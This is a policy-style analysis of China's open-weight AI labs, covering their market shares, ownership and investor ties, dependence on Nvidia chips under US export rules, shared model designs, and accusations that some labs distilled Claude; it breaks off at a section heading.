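The ranking on OpenRouter changes again when models are ranked by spending. In the week of 16 to 22 November, Kimi K3.1 Pro received 10.1% of customer spending on writing code, the largest coding category, second to Claude Opus 5.5 with 22%, according to 刘 (2026), in *中国大模型调用量连续30周第一！DeepSeek霸榜五周*. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 received 5.2%. Across all tasks that week, the DeepSeek model processed 65.1 trillion tokens and Kimi 4.07 trillion, according to *Los LLM chinos extienden su ventaja en el uso de API* (2026), on the Spanish edition of China.org.cn. DeepSeek's model processed 16 times as many tokens overall but received about half as much money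 for writing code, mainly because it is much cheaper.

Moonshot's lead is larger among US companies. *2026: The State of Enterprise AI*, by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures (2026), reports that open models handled 19% of companies' AI usage but received 4% of their spending. The report draws on a survey of about 400 US decision-makers that the polling firm Morning Consult ran from 8 to 26 September. The respondents were together responsible for more than $4 billion of AI spending, according to 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026).

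*全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026) gives the report's breakdown of spending on open models. Kimi received 61%, DeepSeek 15%, Z.ai's GLM 11%, Llama 7%, and Qwen, the most downloaded family in the world, 3%. The survey came two months after the launch of Kimi K3, which cost more than three times as much as its predecessor (李, 2026, *中国大模型，不想只卖API了*). A higher price raises a lab's share of spending even if use stays the same.

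Menlo invests in Anthropic, as 财联社's *Anthropic投资人：美国企业的开源支出账单近9成流向中国公司* (2026) points out, and it marks OpenRouter with the same asterisk as Anthropic, which suggests a stake there too. An Anthropic investor might want closed models to look like the winners, but it has no obvious reason to favour Moonshot over DeepSeek. The sample size is a bigger worry, because with 400 respondents and 4% of spending, a few large customers could change the open-model shares a lot.

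These shares have also changed quickly. Llama was still the most popular open model among companies in mid-2025, according to Menlo's earlier *Mid Year LLM Report 2025* (2025).

Many companies don't pay for open models. Ramp, which handles business expenses, tracks its customers' payments to the platforms that host open and Chinese models. In July 2026, 6.1% of the customers that bought any AI paid for such a platform, up from 4.5% in January, according to Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026).

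Money spent on a Chinese model doesn't necessarily go to the Chinese lab either. A US company can pay a US host to run Kimi, for example. 凤凰网科技's *狂降95%成本！美国大厂疯狂“白嫖”中国AI，背后真相却让人心酸* (2026) argues that the profit isn't going to the model developers.

### Scientists' choices

Researchers depend on Qwen more than on any other open model. In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched 21 million scientific articles and trained classifiers to separate papers that used a language model from those that only mentioned one. This left 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026. Papers that used a single family of models are the most informative, because a paper comparing many models will include the popular ones whatever its authors prefer.

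In the first half of 2026 there were 16,125 such papers, and 44% used an open-weight family. Qwen was in 22.0%, Llama in 8.6% and DeepSeek in 3.0%. Kimi was the sole choice in 19 papers, or 0.1%. The data end before the release of Kimi K3, and research takes months to publish, so the low figure is weak evidence about Moonshot's current models. Qwen probably benefits from its many small versions, which a university group can run and retrain on modest hardware.

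Much of this demand comes from China. After adjusting for field and date, Dunivin estimates that 37.1% of single-family papers with a Chinese institution used a Chinese open-weight model in 2026, compared with 9.2% of papers with no visible link to China. Losing Qwen would therefore affect scientists outside China less than the overall share suggests.

### How concentrated the use is

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares. On a scale from 0 to 1, a monopoly scores 1 and five equal firms score 0.2. Squaring makes large shares count for much more than small ones. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. For Menlo's shares of spending on open models, the sum is:

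0.61² + 0.15² + 0.11² + 0.07² + 0.03² ≈ 0.41

The squared shares of spending add up to 0.41, and Moonshot alone accounts for nine tenths of that sum. One divided by 0.41 is about 2.4, so the market is as concentrated as one with 2.4 equal firms. The breakdown leaves about 3% of spending unassigned, too little to change the result.

The next table applies the same calculation to the other measures. The OpenRouter row uses the week of 16 to 22 November because token counts are available for all the Chinese models in that week's top nine.

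| Measure | Largest lab | Its share | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| US companies' spending on open models, September 2026 | Moonshot | 61% | 2.4 |
| Tokens of the Chinese models in OpenRouter's top nine, November 2026 | DeepSeek | 72% | 1.8 |
| Hugging Face downloads of Chinese language models up to March 2026 | Alibaba | 82% | At most 1.5 |
| Open-weight choices in single-family papers, first half of 2026 | Alibaba | 50% | 3.1 to 3.4 |

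The middle two rows cover only Chinese models. If the spending row did too, its figure would fall from 2.4 to 2.0. Chinese labs' sales to US companies are therefore about as concentrated as their traffic on OpenRouter, but around different labs. Each group of users relies mostly on one lab, so adding up the measures would make the field look more diverse than it is for any one group.

Longpre and colleagues calculated the HHI for the whole history of Hugging Face downloads from June 2020 to August 2025. Concentration among developers was highest at the start, when Google, Meta and OpenAI dominated. It fell steeply after the release of the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, as thousands of hobbyists and online groups began publishing their own versions. It rose again in 2025, which they attribute to the growth of DeepSeek, Qwen and other Chinese developers.

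Even then, concentration was low. The ten largest shares in their data for models created in the year to August 2025 imply an HHI of about 0.05, equivalent to roughly 20 equal developers. This is consistent with the table because their market includes image models, hobbyists and repackagers. Most of those developers couldn't train a large language model, so the figure of 20 is almost useless for estimating how many labs could supply frontier-class weights.

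### Popularity and substitutes

A lab's share of use shows how many people would be disrupted if it stopped releasing models, but not whether they could find a substitute. Two American examples from 凤凰网科技 suggest that switching can be easy. In June 2026 Lindy, a startup with 25 employees, replaced Claude with DeepSeek-V4 as its default model. It reported that its costs of running models fell by about 95%, while its success rate stayed the same and answers were slightly slower. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase made both GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.7 defaults for its engineers, who reach different models through an internal gateway. If one of the two labs stopped, Coinbase would already have the other's model in place.

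Switching to another model family is harder for a company that has trained a model further on its own data, because it would have to repeat at least some of that training. The US coding company Cursor has built on a Chinese open model in this way, according to 观察者网's report on the Menlo survey. Only 10% of AI developers in the survey did such training in 2026, up from 6% a year earlier.

The number of users a lab has is also a poor guide to the quality of what they would lose if it stopped releasing open weights. Alibaba's withdrawal would probably affect more people than any other lab's, but most of them use small models, and Google, Meta and OpenAI also publish alternatives to those. Moonshot's withdrawal would affect fewer people, but Moonshot makes the best open-weight model.

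A lab with a small share may still be able to make models that people want to use. Xiaomi's share of open-model use on OpenRouter rose from zero in November 2025 to more than a quarter two months later.

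## Shared owners and funders

If one lab stops publishing models, users can switch to another that still does, but a shared owner could stop both. In December 2025, Meinhardt and colleagues reported that Alibaba and Tencent had each invested in both Moonshot and Z.ai, that state entities had also funded Z.ai, and that DeepSeek's money came from High-Flyer, the hedge fund it grew out of. Alibaba has also invested in MiniMax, according to 上海证券报's *阿里合计持股长鑫科技近5%，超过董事长朱一明*. Alibaba therefore owns one of the six labs near the top of the open-weight rankings in 2026 and has invested in three others.

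Since the Stanford brief, DeepSeek has taken outside money for the first time, Z.ai and MiniMax have listed in Hong Kong, and Moonshot's valuation has risen from about $4 billion to $35 billion.

| Lab | Known owners and investors | Known tie to another lab or its owner |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Founder Liang Wenfeng, about 67%; Tencent, about 4%; the battery maker CATL, about 3%; a national AI fund, 0.39% (November 2026) | Tencent, a minority investor without votes |
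| Moonshot | Founder Yang Zhilin; Alibaba, about 36% in fiscal 2024 and probably less now; Tencent | Alibaba, a large investor that also supplies chips |
| Z.ai | Public shareholders; Alibaba, Tencent, Xiaomi and state entities among its earlier backers | Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi, as investors |
| MiniMax | Public shareholders; Alibaba among its earlier backers | Alibaba, as an investor |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | Widely spread public shareholders; the largest holder in management has 1.5% (June 2026) | Invests in Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax |
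| Xiaomi | Public shareholders | Invested in Z.ai in 2023 |

The figures for DeepSeek are the most precise because they come from China's company register. 川观新闻's *梁文锋股权被稀释！深度求索工商变更落地，DeepSeek前五大股东曝光* (2026) lists the lab's five registered shareholders after a change on 17 November 2026. Liang holds 25.6% in his own name, and the partnership Ningbo Cheng'en holds 49.7%. Including his indirect holdings, Liang has about 67.4%, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026). Two more partnerships hold outside investors' shares, one with 17.3% and the other with 7.0%.

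Tencent's 4% stake in DeepSeek is an estimate from the prices of the two funding rounds. In the first, the national AI fund paid about 980 million yuan (郑, 2026, *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*) for 0.28% of the company (东方财富网, 2026, *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股*). At that price, Tencent's 10 billion yuan bought about 2.9%, which the second round diluted to 2.4%. Tencent then paid another 10 billion yuan for 9.6% of the partnership that holds 17.3% of DeepSeek, which adds about 1.7%.

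Alibaba's current share of Moonshot is harder to establish. It paid about $800 million in fiscal 2024 for a preferred-share stake of about 36%, but later rounds may have diluted it, according to DoNews' *一把爆赚千亿，阿里投遍AI，能否再造阿里系* (2026). The July 2026 round alone raised $3.5 billion at a valuation of $35 billion, according to ChinaTechNews' *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026), whose title gives the valuation in Singapore dollars. New investors therefore received roughly a tenth of the company. Moonshot's listing documents should eventually give the exact stake, but the company filed them confidentially around the start of September, according to 钛媒体's *杨植麟即将拿到大结果*.

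Moonshot's ownership could also change through a legal dispute. In a Hong Kong arbitration, the AI company Recurrent.ai and its investors are claiming equity equal to 10.5% of Moonshot's original shares, according to DoNews' *月之暗面IPO前陷股东仲裁纠纷，涉虚假陈述与数据转移指控* (2026), a short AI-generated news item.

### What a stake allows an investor to do

The weakest tie is a minority stake. It gives the investor a share of any profits and usually some votes, but management normally decides whether to publish a model's weights, and a shareholder with 4% can't alone overrule that decision.

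Tencent and CATL have no votes at DeepSeek because they are limited partners in the investors' partnerships, where they supply money and a general partner makes the decisions. The general partner is Hangzhou Chengce, a company 99% owned by Liang. Chengce's share of the capital fell from 83.33% to 0.0001% when 31 outside investors joined the second-round partnership, but it remained in charge. Only the national AI fund holds its shares directly, and its 0.39% stake is far too small to block anything.

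DeepSeek could insist on these terms because more investors wanted to join than it would accept. Some asked for better terms but found almost no room to negotiate, according to *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (杨, 2026). One state-owned investor stayed out because its rules didn't allow it to invest through such a structure.

A board seat or a veto is a stronger tie. A director hears about plans early and can argue against them, but can be outvoted. A veto is a contractual right to block certain decisions, typically the sale of the company or the issue of new shares. Venture capital contracts often also require investors' consent before a company sells or licenses important technology outside its ordinary business. An investor might cite such a clause to try to block a release of weights, but the argument would be weak at a lab that publishes weights several times a year. Hong Kong's stock exchange generally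 makes companies end these special rights when they list. Z.ai and MiniMax have listed there, so any special rights Alibaba or Tencent had at those labs have probably lapsed. Moonshot has not listed, so any they have there may still be in force.

The strongest tie is a majority of the votes. Whoever holds it can stop any release by replacing the directors, who can replace the managers. Founders often keep a majority of the votes after selling most of the shares, either by giving their own shares extra votes or by running the partnerships that hold other people's shares. Liang has most of DeepSeek's votes and most of its economic ownership, so he can keep publishing its weights even if every outside investor objects.

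Of these ties, only control thus reliably lets an investor stop a release. A veto works if its wording covers releases, and a small stake isn't enough. An investor can also have influence that doesn't come from its shares. In August 2026 Moonshot obtained the use of about 20,000 Nvidia chips from Alibaba, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by 财闻's *据报月之暗面与阿里达成2万张英伟达芯片协议 阿里巴巴-W早盘涨超7%* (2026). A threat to withdraw those chips might worry Moonshot more than a shareholder vote.

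### Alibaba as Moonshot's investor and rival

A private request to delay a release would probably leave no public trace, so the best available evidence is what the labs did. If Alibaba directed the labs it had invested in, they would likely have avoided competing with Qwen, or at least followed Alibaba's policy on which models to publish.

Moonshot did neither. It released the weights of its flagship Kimi K2 in July 2025, when Alibaba was still keeping its own largest models closed. On 27 July the following year, it released the weights of Kimi K3, 17 days before Alibaba released those of Qwen3.8. The two companies were also competing for the same customers. Kimi K3 attracted so many users within 48 hours of its launch that Moonshot stopped accepting new individual subscribers on 19 July. According to DoNews, Alibaba added a preview of Qwen3.8-Max to several of its paid products the same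 week.

The 2025 releases of Moonshot and Z.ai don't look coordinated either, even though Alibaba and Tencent had invested in both labs. They published rival flagships, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, in the same month. Z.ai used the permissive MIT licence, while Moonshot's licence also required the largest commercial users to credit the model. Alibaba had chosen a third licence, Apache 2.0, for Qwen3 in April.

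Moonshot's releases show that Alibaba tolerated an open competitor, but they don't prove that Alibaba had no means of stopping one. Alibaba may not have wanted Moonshot to hold back, because a popular Kimi model makes Alibaba's stake in Moonshot more valuable and can bring Alibaba's cloud business orders for computing power.

Alibaba has also become a less controlling investor, according to 腾讯科技's *76亿押注长鑫，阿里投资之变*. Ten years ago it would buy a minority stake, increase it and often take over the company, as it did with the delivery service Ele.me within two years of first investing. Now it buys into many AI companies early and leaves them independent. 腾讯科技 is the news arm of Tencent, an old rival with no obvious reason to flatter Alibaba. Still, the older pattern shows that a minority stake can grow into control, and a struggling lab would find a takeover harder to refuse than Moonshot does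 today.

### State money and the stock market

*DeepSeek千亿融资落地？* (刘, 2026) reports that state investors put up 27% of the 105.5 billion yuan DeepSeek raised in its second round. The round's investors together bought about 17% of the company, so the state's share is just under 5%. The state investors include the telephone operators China Mobile and China Telecom, and they have no more votes than Tencent.

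Together with the earlier state funding of Z.ai, this gives several public bodies an interest in more than one lab's success, but it doesn't let them block releases by voting. The government's power over the labs comes mainly from its regulators. Moonshot, for example, has been reorganising and bringing in state-backed investors in the hope of getting approval to list in Hong Kong, according to a Financial Times report summarised by 杨 (2026) in *消息称月之暗面将完成Pre-IPO融资，正调整公司架构*. One obstacle is an offshore entity through which it raised dollars from international investors. DoNews' *月之暗面拟赴港沪两地上市，估值约500亿美元*, another AI-generated item, reports that the restructuring was still unfinished on 10 September and that the target for the listing is early 2027.

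Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, about two months after it filed for approval. A company waiting for approval has a reason to avoid any release that officials might dislike, so either officials didn't object to this one, or the pending application didn't give them enough influence to prevent it.

Listing also creates pressures that continue after the approval. A listed company must publish regular accounts and tell shareholders about important risks, so its managers have to explain in public how giving away the weights fits with making money. Z.ai's revenue grew fivefold to 954 million yuan in the first half of 2026, and 86.5% of it came from its API and developer platform, according to 李. Other companies can host Z.ai's open models and compete for the same customers. Shareholders who think releasing the weights costs too much can't order Z.ai to stop, but they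 can sell their shares. If enough of them sell, the share price falls and it becomes more expensive for Z.ai to raise money to train its next model.

DeepSeek may soon face the same demands. Liang once said he was in no hurry to list the company, but in September it hired a chief financial officer from the investment industry. 郑 confirms that DeepSeek has hired the broker CITIC Securities, which has an affiliate among DeepSeek's investors, to prepare a listing in Shanghai. 刘 reports a plan to apply by the end of 2026 and start trading in 2027. If Moonshot and DeepSeek keep to their schedules, all six labs will be listed companies, or parts of listed companies, by the end of 2027. A long slump in Chinese AI shares could then push all of them to look for more revenue at the same time, even though no single owner controls them.

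### Counting the groups

Ant, the payments company affiliated with Alibaba, is the hardest lab to classify. The August 2025 ranking by Interconnects has three entries linked to Alibaba: the Qwen team, a research arm of Alibaba's international shopping business, and inclusionAI, which publishes Ant's open models. The shopping arm clearly belongs with Qwen, because it has the same owner and mostly builds on Qwen's models. Ant is a separate company with its own model series, Ling. It counts as a separate decision-maker if its managers could keep publishing open models after Alibaba had stopped, but Interconnects describes it as an "affiliate", which isn't enough to tell. Either way, the count of frontier labs is the same, since none of Ant's open models was among the leaders in 2026.

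Under a strict rule, two labs belong to the same group only if one person or company can decide whether both release their weights. This gives six groups: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax, Alibaba and Xiaomi. The count assumes that Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi hold only ordinary minority stakes in these startups. Moonshot is the least certain case. If Alibaba can veto its releases, the count falls to five.

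Under a loose rule, two labs are linked if one has invested in the other or if they share a major corporate investor. All six labs then form a single group. Alibaba has invested in Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax. It isn't among DeepSeek's 31 second-round investors, but DeepSeek shares Tencent as an investor with Moonshot and Z.ai. Xiaomi backed a 2.5 billion yuan fundraising that Z.ai, then called Zhipu, announced in October 2023. That is Xiaomi's only known link to the other five, so without it the labs would form two groups.

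The strict count is the better guide to who can stop a release today, because Tencent's investment in DeepSeek gives it no vote there, and Alibaba's investment in Moonshot didn't keep Moonshot from competing with Alibaba's Qwen models. The loose count is more useful for judging funding risk. Tencent has invested in DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, the three Chinese labs with the highest-scoring open models in November 2026, so all three could lose a backer at once if Tencent ran short of money or the government told it to stop investing.

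## Shared chips, designs and training data

Labs with different owners can still depend on the same chips, designs and training data. To train a large model, a lab needs thousands of specialised chips, a design for the network and trillions of words of text. The best chips come from Nvidia, a US company, and the US government decides which of them Chinese firms may buy. Many of the designs come from DeepSeek's published work, and some of the training data may come from US models such as Claude. If one of these sources were cut off, several labs could slow down at once.

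### Nvidia chips, bought and rented

Labs use chips to train models and to run finished models for users, which is called inference. A lab short of training chips soon has no new weights to publish. If it is short only of inference chips, it has to turn customers away but can still publish weights for others to run.

Training has two main stages. In pre-training, the more demanding one, a model learns basic patterns from huge amounts of text. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions. As of June 2026, Chinese companies widely used domestic chips for inference, but no top Chinese model was known to have gone through pre-training on them, according to Shen (2026), in *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?*

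Moonshot, which makes the strongest open-weight model, is the best-documented user of Nvidia chips. It trained Kimi K2 on H800s, according to InfoQ (2025). The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, with slower links between chips to comply with US export rules. Moonshot designed the training setup to run on any multiple of 32 eight-chip servers because the number available kept changing.

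In July 2026 the US government said that Moonshot had bought systems with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips and rented time on foreign clouds to help train its models. Ferreira (2026), in *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*, describes this as getting around both US export controls and Chinese import controls. Moonshot's launch announcement for Kimi K3 (Kimi, 2026) doesn't name the chips used to train the model, but it mentions evaluations on the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip designed for the Chinese market.

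In November, Bloomberg reported on documents that show Moonshot renting 32 servers in China with B300s, a banned Blackwell chip. Moonshot disputes the documents (Stan, 2026, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*).

Chinese companies can also use Nvidia chips that never enter China. In March 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with 60 hard disks full of data, because their employer had rented about 300 servers there, according to 虎嗅's *中国AI大迁徙* (2026). Companies later rented such servers remotely. The article cites an estimate that Chinese firms could access computing power abroad equal to about a million H100s, three quarters of it in Southeast Asia.

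### What the US rules of 2026 cover

On 31 May 2026 BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, published *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*. The guidance confirms an existing requirement that exporters get a licence to sell advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the buyer itself is.

BIS introduced that requirement in November 2023. The AI Diffusion Rule later moved it to a different part of the regulations, so when BIS decided not to enforce that rule, exporters could wonder whether the older requirement had lapsed too. BIS says it had not. In June, *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (BIS, 2026) added that the requirement also covers products containing the chips. Quartz (2026) reported that it was unclear whether Chinese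 AI companies had used subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia to buy Blackwell chips without licences in the meantime.

The guidance applied to buying chips, not renting them. As late as 6 November, US law did not stop cloud companies from selling computing time to Chinese customers, according to *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds* (Hess, 2026). Moonshot was asking European data centres mainly about inference but also about training clusters, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*.

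The remote-access rule that took effect on 19 November also restricts renting chips. Data centres now need a licence to provide "significant" computing power from advanced chips to companies with a Chinese headquarters or parent, according to Morrison Foerster. Exporters also need a licence to ship such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is a qualifying US-owned company. 虎嗅 puts the threshold for renting at about 750 H100s, with a grace period until about February 2027, and reports that Moonshot has given up a $150 million lease of B300s in Indonesia.

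How much this threshold restricts a lab depends on the size of the model. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter for each token of training text. *GLM-5* (2026), Z.ai's technical report, gives 40 billion active parameters and 28.5 trillion tokens:

6 × 40 billion × 28.5 trillion ≈ 6.8 × 10²⁴ operations

At 40% of their top speed, 750 H100s perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second and would need almost nine months to train a model like GLM-5. Kimi K3 has 104 billion active parameters, according to its technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), so training it on the same amount of text would take the same chips almost two years. A Chinese lab could therefore still slowly train a model like GLM-5 abroad without a licence, but a successor to Kimi K3 would be out of date before it was finished. On the same assumptions, the 256 chips in Bloomberg's documents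 would need well over a year to train K3, so they are unlikely to have been its main training cluster.

Three unnamed people told Reuters that, before the rule appeared, a large Chinese cloud provider had discussed reserving capacity abroad and smaller labs were considering the same in Southeast Asia, according to Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026). If they are right, the end of the grace period in February will affect Moonshot and other labs on the same day.

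### What could replace the rented chips

The quickest replacement would be more Nvidia chips bought legally. In January 2026, BIS began reviewing licence applications to sell China the H200, an older chip than the Blackwells, case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). But BIS would still have to approve the sales, and Beijing would have to let the chips in.

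DeepSeek is less exposed to the new rule than Moonshot. It trains its models in China, according to 虎嗅, and ran post-training for V4 Pro on about 1,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. That run is the best evidence that a leading lab can train on domestic hardware, but post-training is the less demanding stage. DeepSeek also published some of the low-level software it wrote for Ascend, which could save other labs part of the work. Training in China doesn't rule out using Nvidia chips. *GLM-5* notes that DeepSeek chose part of V3's design to suit Nvidia's H800.

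Z.ai has gone further with inference, adapting GLM-5 to seven Chinese chip platforms, including Huawei's Ascend and those of Cambricon and Moore Threads. To fit the model on a single Huawei machine, Z.ai stored the experts, which contain most of the model's weights, at four bits per weight. These adaptations don't show which chips Z.ai uses for training.

Running inference on domestic chips can still help training indirectly. 虎嗅 reports that ByteDance's chatbot Doubao has more than 200 million daily users, and that demand for inference is taking chips away from training and slowing the release of flagship models. A company that moves inference to Huawei chips can use its Nvidia chips for training. However, new data centres take time to build. A planned site in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, is to have 800 megawatts of capacity, and the first 120 megawatts will take a year to deliver.

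The US government can't switch off the Nvidia chips already in China, so a successful block on rentals would delay larger models, probably by months, but not end releases. Moonshot would be affected most because its models are the largest and it has looked hardest for capacity abroad. The 20,000 Nvidia chips it obtained from Alibaba in August would reduce the effect but make it more dependent on a rival.

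### Designs that pass between labs

Labs often publish their model designs in technical reports, and DeepSeek's designs have been especially influential. Published designs matter more when chips are scarce, because most recent design ideas save computing power or memory.

The most widespread shared design is the mixture of experts. It splits much of the network into blocks called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token, so most of the weights are unused for any given token. Mistral had used it before DeepSeek, as Meinhardt and colleagues point out, but DeepSeek's releases of December 2024 and January 2025 had a particularly effective version, with many small experts plus shared ones that process every token. GLM-5 has 256 experts. Kimi K3 has 896 and uses 16 of them at a time, alongside a shared expert.

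DeepSeek's other main contribution is multi-head latent attention, which it published in 2024. Attention is the calculation by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it processes the current one. The model normally keeps a record of every earlier token, which takes up a lot of memory in long documents. Multi-head latent attention compresses that record, and Kimi K2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5 all use it.

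DeepSeek Sparse Attention, from 2025, reduces the amount of calculation instead. A small component called an indexer scores each earlier token, and the model then applies full attention only to those with the highest scores. *LongStraw* (2026), a paper on training with very long texts, gives the formula as it applies to Z.ai's GLM-5.2:

score(t, s) = Σⱼ wₜ,ⱼ × ReLU(qₜ,ⱼ · kₛ)

The current token is t, and s is an earlier one. Each of 32 scoring units, numbered j, compares a list of numbers q for the current token with a list k for the earlier one. ReLU replaces negative results with zero, and w sets how much each unit counts. The model keeps at most 2,048 tokens, about 1% of a 200,000-token document. Z.ai reports a smaller reduction in attention work, by a factor of 1.5 to 2 for long texts, presumably in part because the indexer still has to score every earlier token.

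Z.ai and Moonshot have both added their own ideas. In Z.ai's tests, latent attention performed worse than an older method. Z.ai closed most of the gap by changing training to adjust each attention head (one of the parallel units that do the comparing) separately. Five months later, Moonshot described a similar technique for Kimi K3, though Moonshot may have developed it independently. Z.ai also designed GLM-5.2 so that 57 of its 78 layers reuse token selections from the other 21, which avoids repeating the indexer's work.

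Moonshot's biggest change is Kimi Delta Attention, which replaces the growing record of earlier tokens with a fixed-size summary that the model updates with each token. It is Moonshot's own version of Gated DeltaNet, a published method, according to 송 (2026), in *키미 K3.1 프로, 오푸스 5.5보다 작업당 비용 2.8배 저렴*. Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, counts 69 Kimi Delta Attention layers among the 93 in Kimi K3. The other 24 used DeepSeek's latent attention, but Moonshot switched them all to DeepSeek Sparse Attention in Kimi K3.1 Pro.

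Z.ai has in turn borrowed from Moonshot. Raschka's *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes* describes a model with 34 layers that use Moonshot's Kimi Delta Attention and 11 that use DeepSeek's methods. The table shows where the main parts of these models come from.

| Method | What it does | Whose version | Models that use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-head latent attention | Compresses the record of earlier tokens | DeepSeek | Kimi K2, Kimi K3, GLM-5 |
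| Sparse attention with an indexer | Reads only the most relevant earlier tokens | DeepSeek | GLM-5, GLM-5.3-Flash, Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Hyper-connections | Widens the path that carries information between layers | DeepSeek | GLM-5.3-Flash |
| Kimi Delta Attention | Keeps a running summary of fixed size | Moonshot | Kimi K3, Kimi K3.1 Pro, GLM-5.3-Flash |
| Attention residuals | Lets a layer draw selectively on the results of earlier layers | Moonshot | Kimi K3 |
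| LatentMoE | Compresses the data that goes to the experts | Essentially the same as in Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra | Kimi K3 |

MiniMax published its own sparse attention method in *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026). The paper cites Native Sparse Attention, an earlier DeepSeek method. MiniMax therefore knew of DeepSeek's work, but the citation doesn't show that it copied the design.

### Whether shared designs make the supply more fragile

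If DeepSeek stopped publishing its methods, Z.ai and Moonshot would lose a source of improvements at the same time. They would keep everything already published, and both have shown that they can develop new methods themselves. Moonshot estimates that changes to design, data and training together made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2, so the lab could reach the same level of ability with about 40% of the computing power. If so, better methods can also make up for some missing chips.

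Published designs also help other labs replace a leader that stops releasing its models. Z.ai, for example, adopted DeepSeek's sparse attention with relatively little further training. It converted a model it had already trained with ordinary latent attention, using a short warm-up and 20 billion more tokens. DeepSeek had used 943.7 billion tokens for its own conversion, about 47 times as many. In Z.ai's tests on long texts, the converted model scored higher than the original on one set of questions (86.0 against 79.7), lower on another (63.0 against 66.3), and about the same on the rest.

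Similar designs also make it easier for users to switch between models. A hosting company that has written fast software for DeepSeek's sparse attention can reuse much of it for GLM-5 or Kimi K3.1 Pro.

A lab needs more than a similar design to catch up. GLM-5.3-Flash combines nearly the same types of attention as Kimi K3.1 Pro, but Z.ai's best open model was still far behind Moonshot's in November. Part of the difference comes from size and part from post-training, for which Moonshot says it used more computing power on K3.1 Pro than on K3. A lab that copies a model's design from a technical report still has to obtain the chips and prepare the data.

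### Labs that build on another lab's weights

Some organisations that publish models depend far more directly on another lab, because they start from its released weights and skip pre-training, the most expensive step. Many Chinese labs began this way with Meta's Llama after 2022, according to Meinhardt and colleagues.

By the summer of 2025, Qwen was the usual starting point. Interconnects cites InternVL, a series of image and text models closely tied to the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Early versions mostly used the group's own language model, but InternVL3 relies on Qwen. Skywork has stopped pre-training its own models, and its R1V3 builds on InternVL3, which builds on Qwen2.5. The release lists therefore show three organisations, but only Alibaba pre-trained the underlying language model.

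Skywork's OR1 similarly started from a Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained further on R1's answers. Huawei also faced accusations that it reused Qwen's weights in its Pangu models without disclosing it. If that were true, Huawei would have depended on Alibaba for the weights even though it makes its own AI chips.

If Alibaba stopped releasing weights, these groups could keep using the old ones or switch to another lab's, but they couldn't replace Alibaba because they don't pre-train new base models. Counting them as independent sources would therefore overstate the supply. This objection doesn't apply to Z.ai, which borrowed parts of GLM-5's design but pre-trained its weights from scratch, or to Moonshot, which did the same with Kimi K2, on 15.5 trillion tokens.

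### Training on another model's answers

Distillation, or training a model on another model's outputs, is a common and often legitimate technique. DeepSeek used it openly in January 2025, when it trained several small Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1. According to the lab's R1 paper, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6% of the problems in a US mathematics competition after distillation, compared with 47.0% when DeepSeek trained the same base model by trial and error instead.

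US companies object when Chinese labs distill closed models, whose terms forbid it. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three labs of distilling Claude on a large scale. It counted more than 13 million exchanges by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek. OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek that month in a memo to a US House committee. In late October 송 still listed distillation as an unresolved question about Kimi K3.1 Pro.

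DeepSeek had answered an earlier version of the charge in 2025, when the journal Nature reviewed its paper on R1. The lab told the reviewers that it had not trained R1 on reasoning examples copied from OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that it had trained the underlying model on web pages, some of which contained text written by other AI systems. The reply doesn't cover what DeepSeek or the other labs did after R1.

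Anthropic's figures measure traffic, which is a poor measure of how much the labs gained. If every exchange became one training example, Moonshot would have had about four times as many examples as DeepSeek used to train its small models, MiniMax about 16 times as many, and DeepSeek itself less than a fifth as many. But those small models were learning from a much stronger one, and a lab whose own model is already near the frontier has less to gain from each answer.

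Distillation on this scale could not have replaced pre-training. Even if each of MiniMax's exchanges contained 10,000 tokens, they would total 130 billion tokens, less than 0.5% of the number Z.ai used to train GLM-5's base model. The likely benefit is in post-training, where a smaller amount of good data can change a model's behaviour a lot. Anthropic has accused three of the six leading Chinese labs of distillation, so an effective block could slow all three together.

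The labs would have other ways to produce such data. For GLM-5, Z.ai built more than 10,000 practice environments from real software projects. Automated tests in them check whether the model's code works, so the model can learn without copying a stronger model's answers. Labs can also distil one another's open models. They already have the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and neither Anthropic nor Moonshot can cut off their access.

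## Why each firm publishes its weights, and how firms hold back

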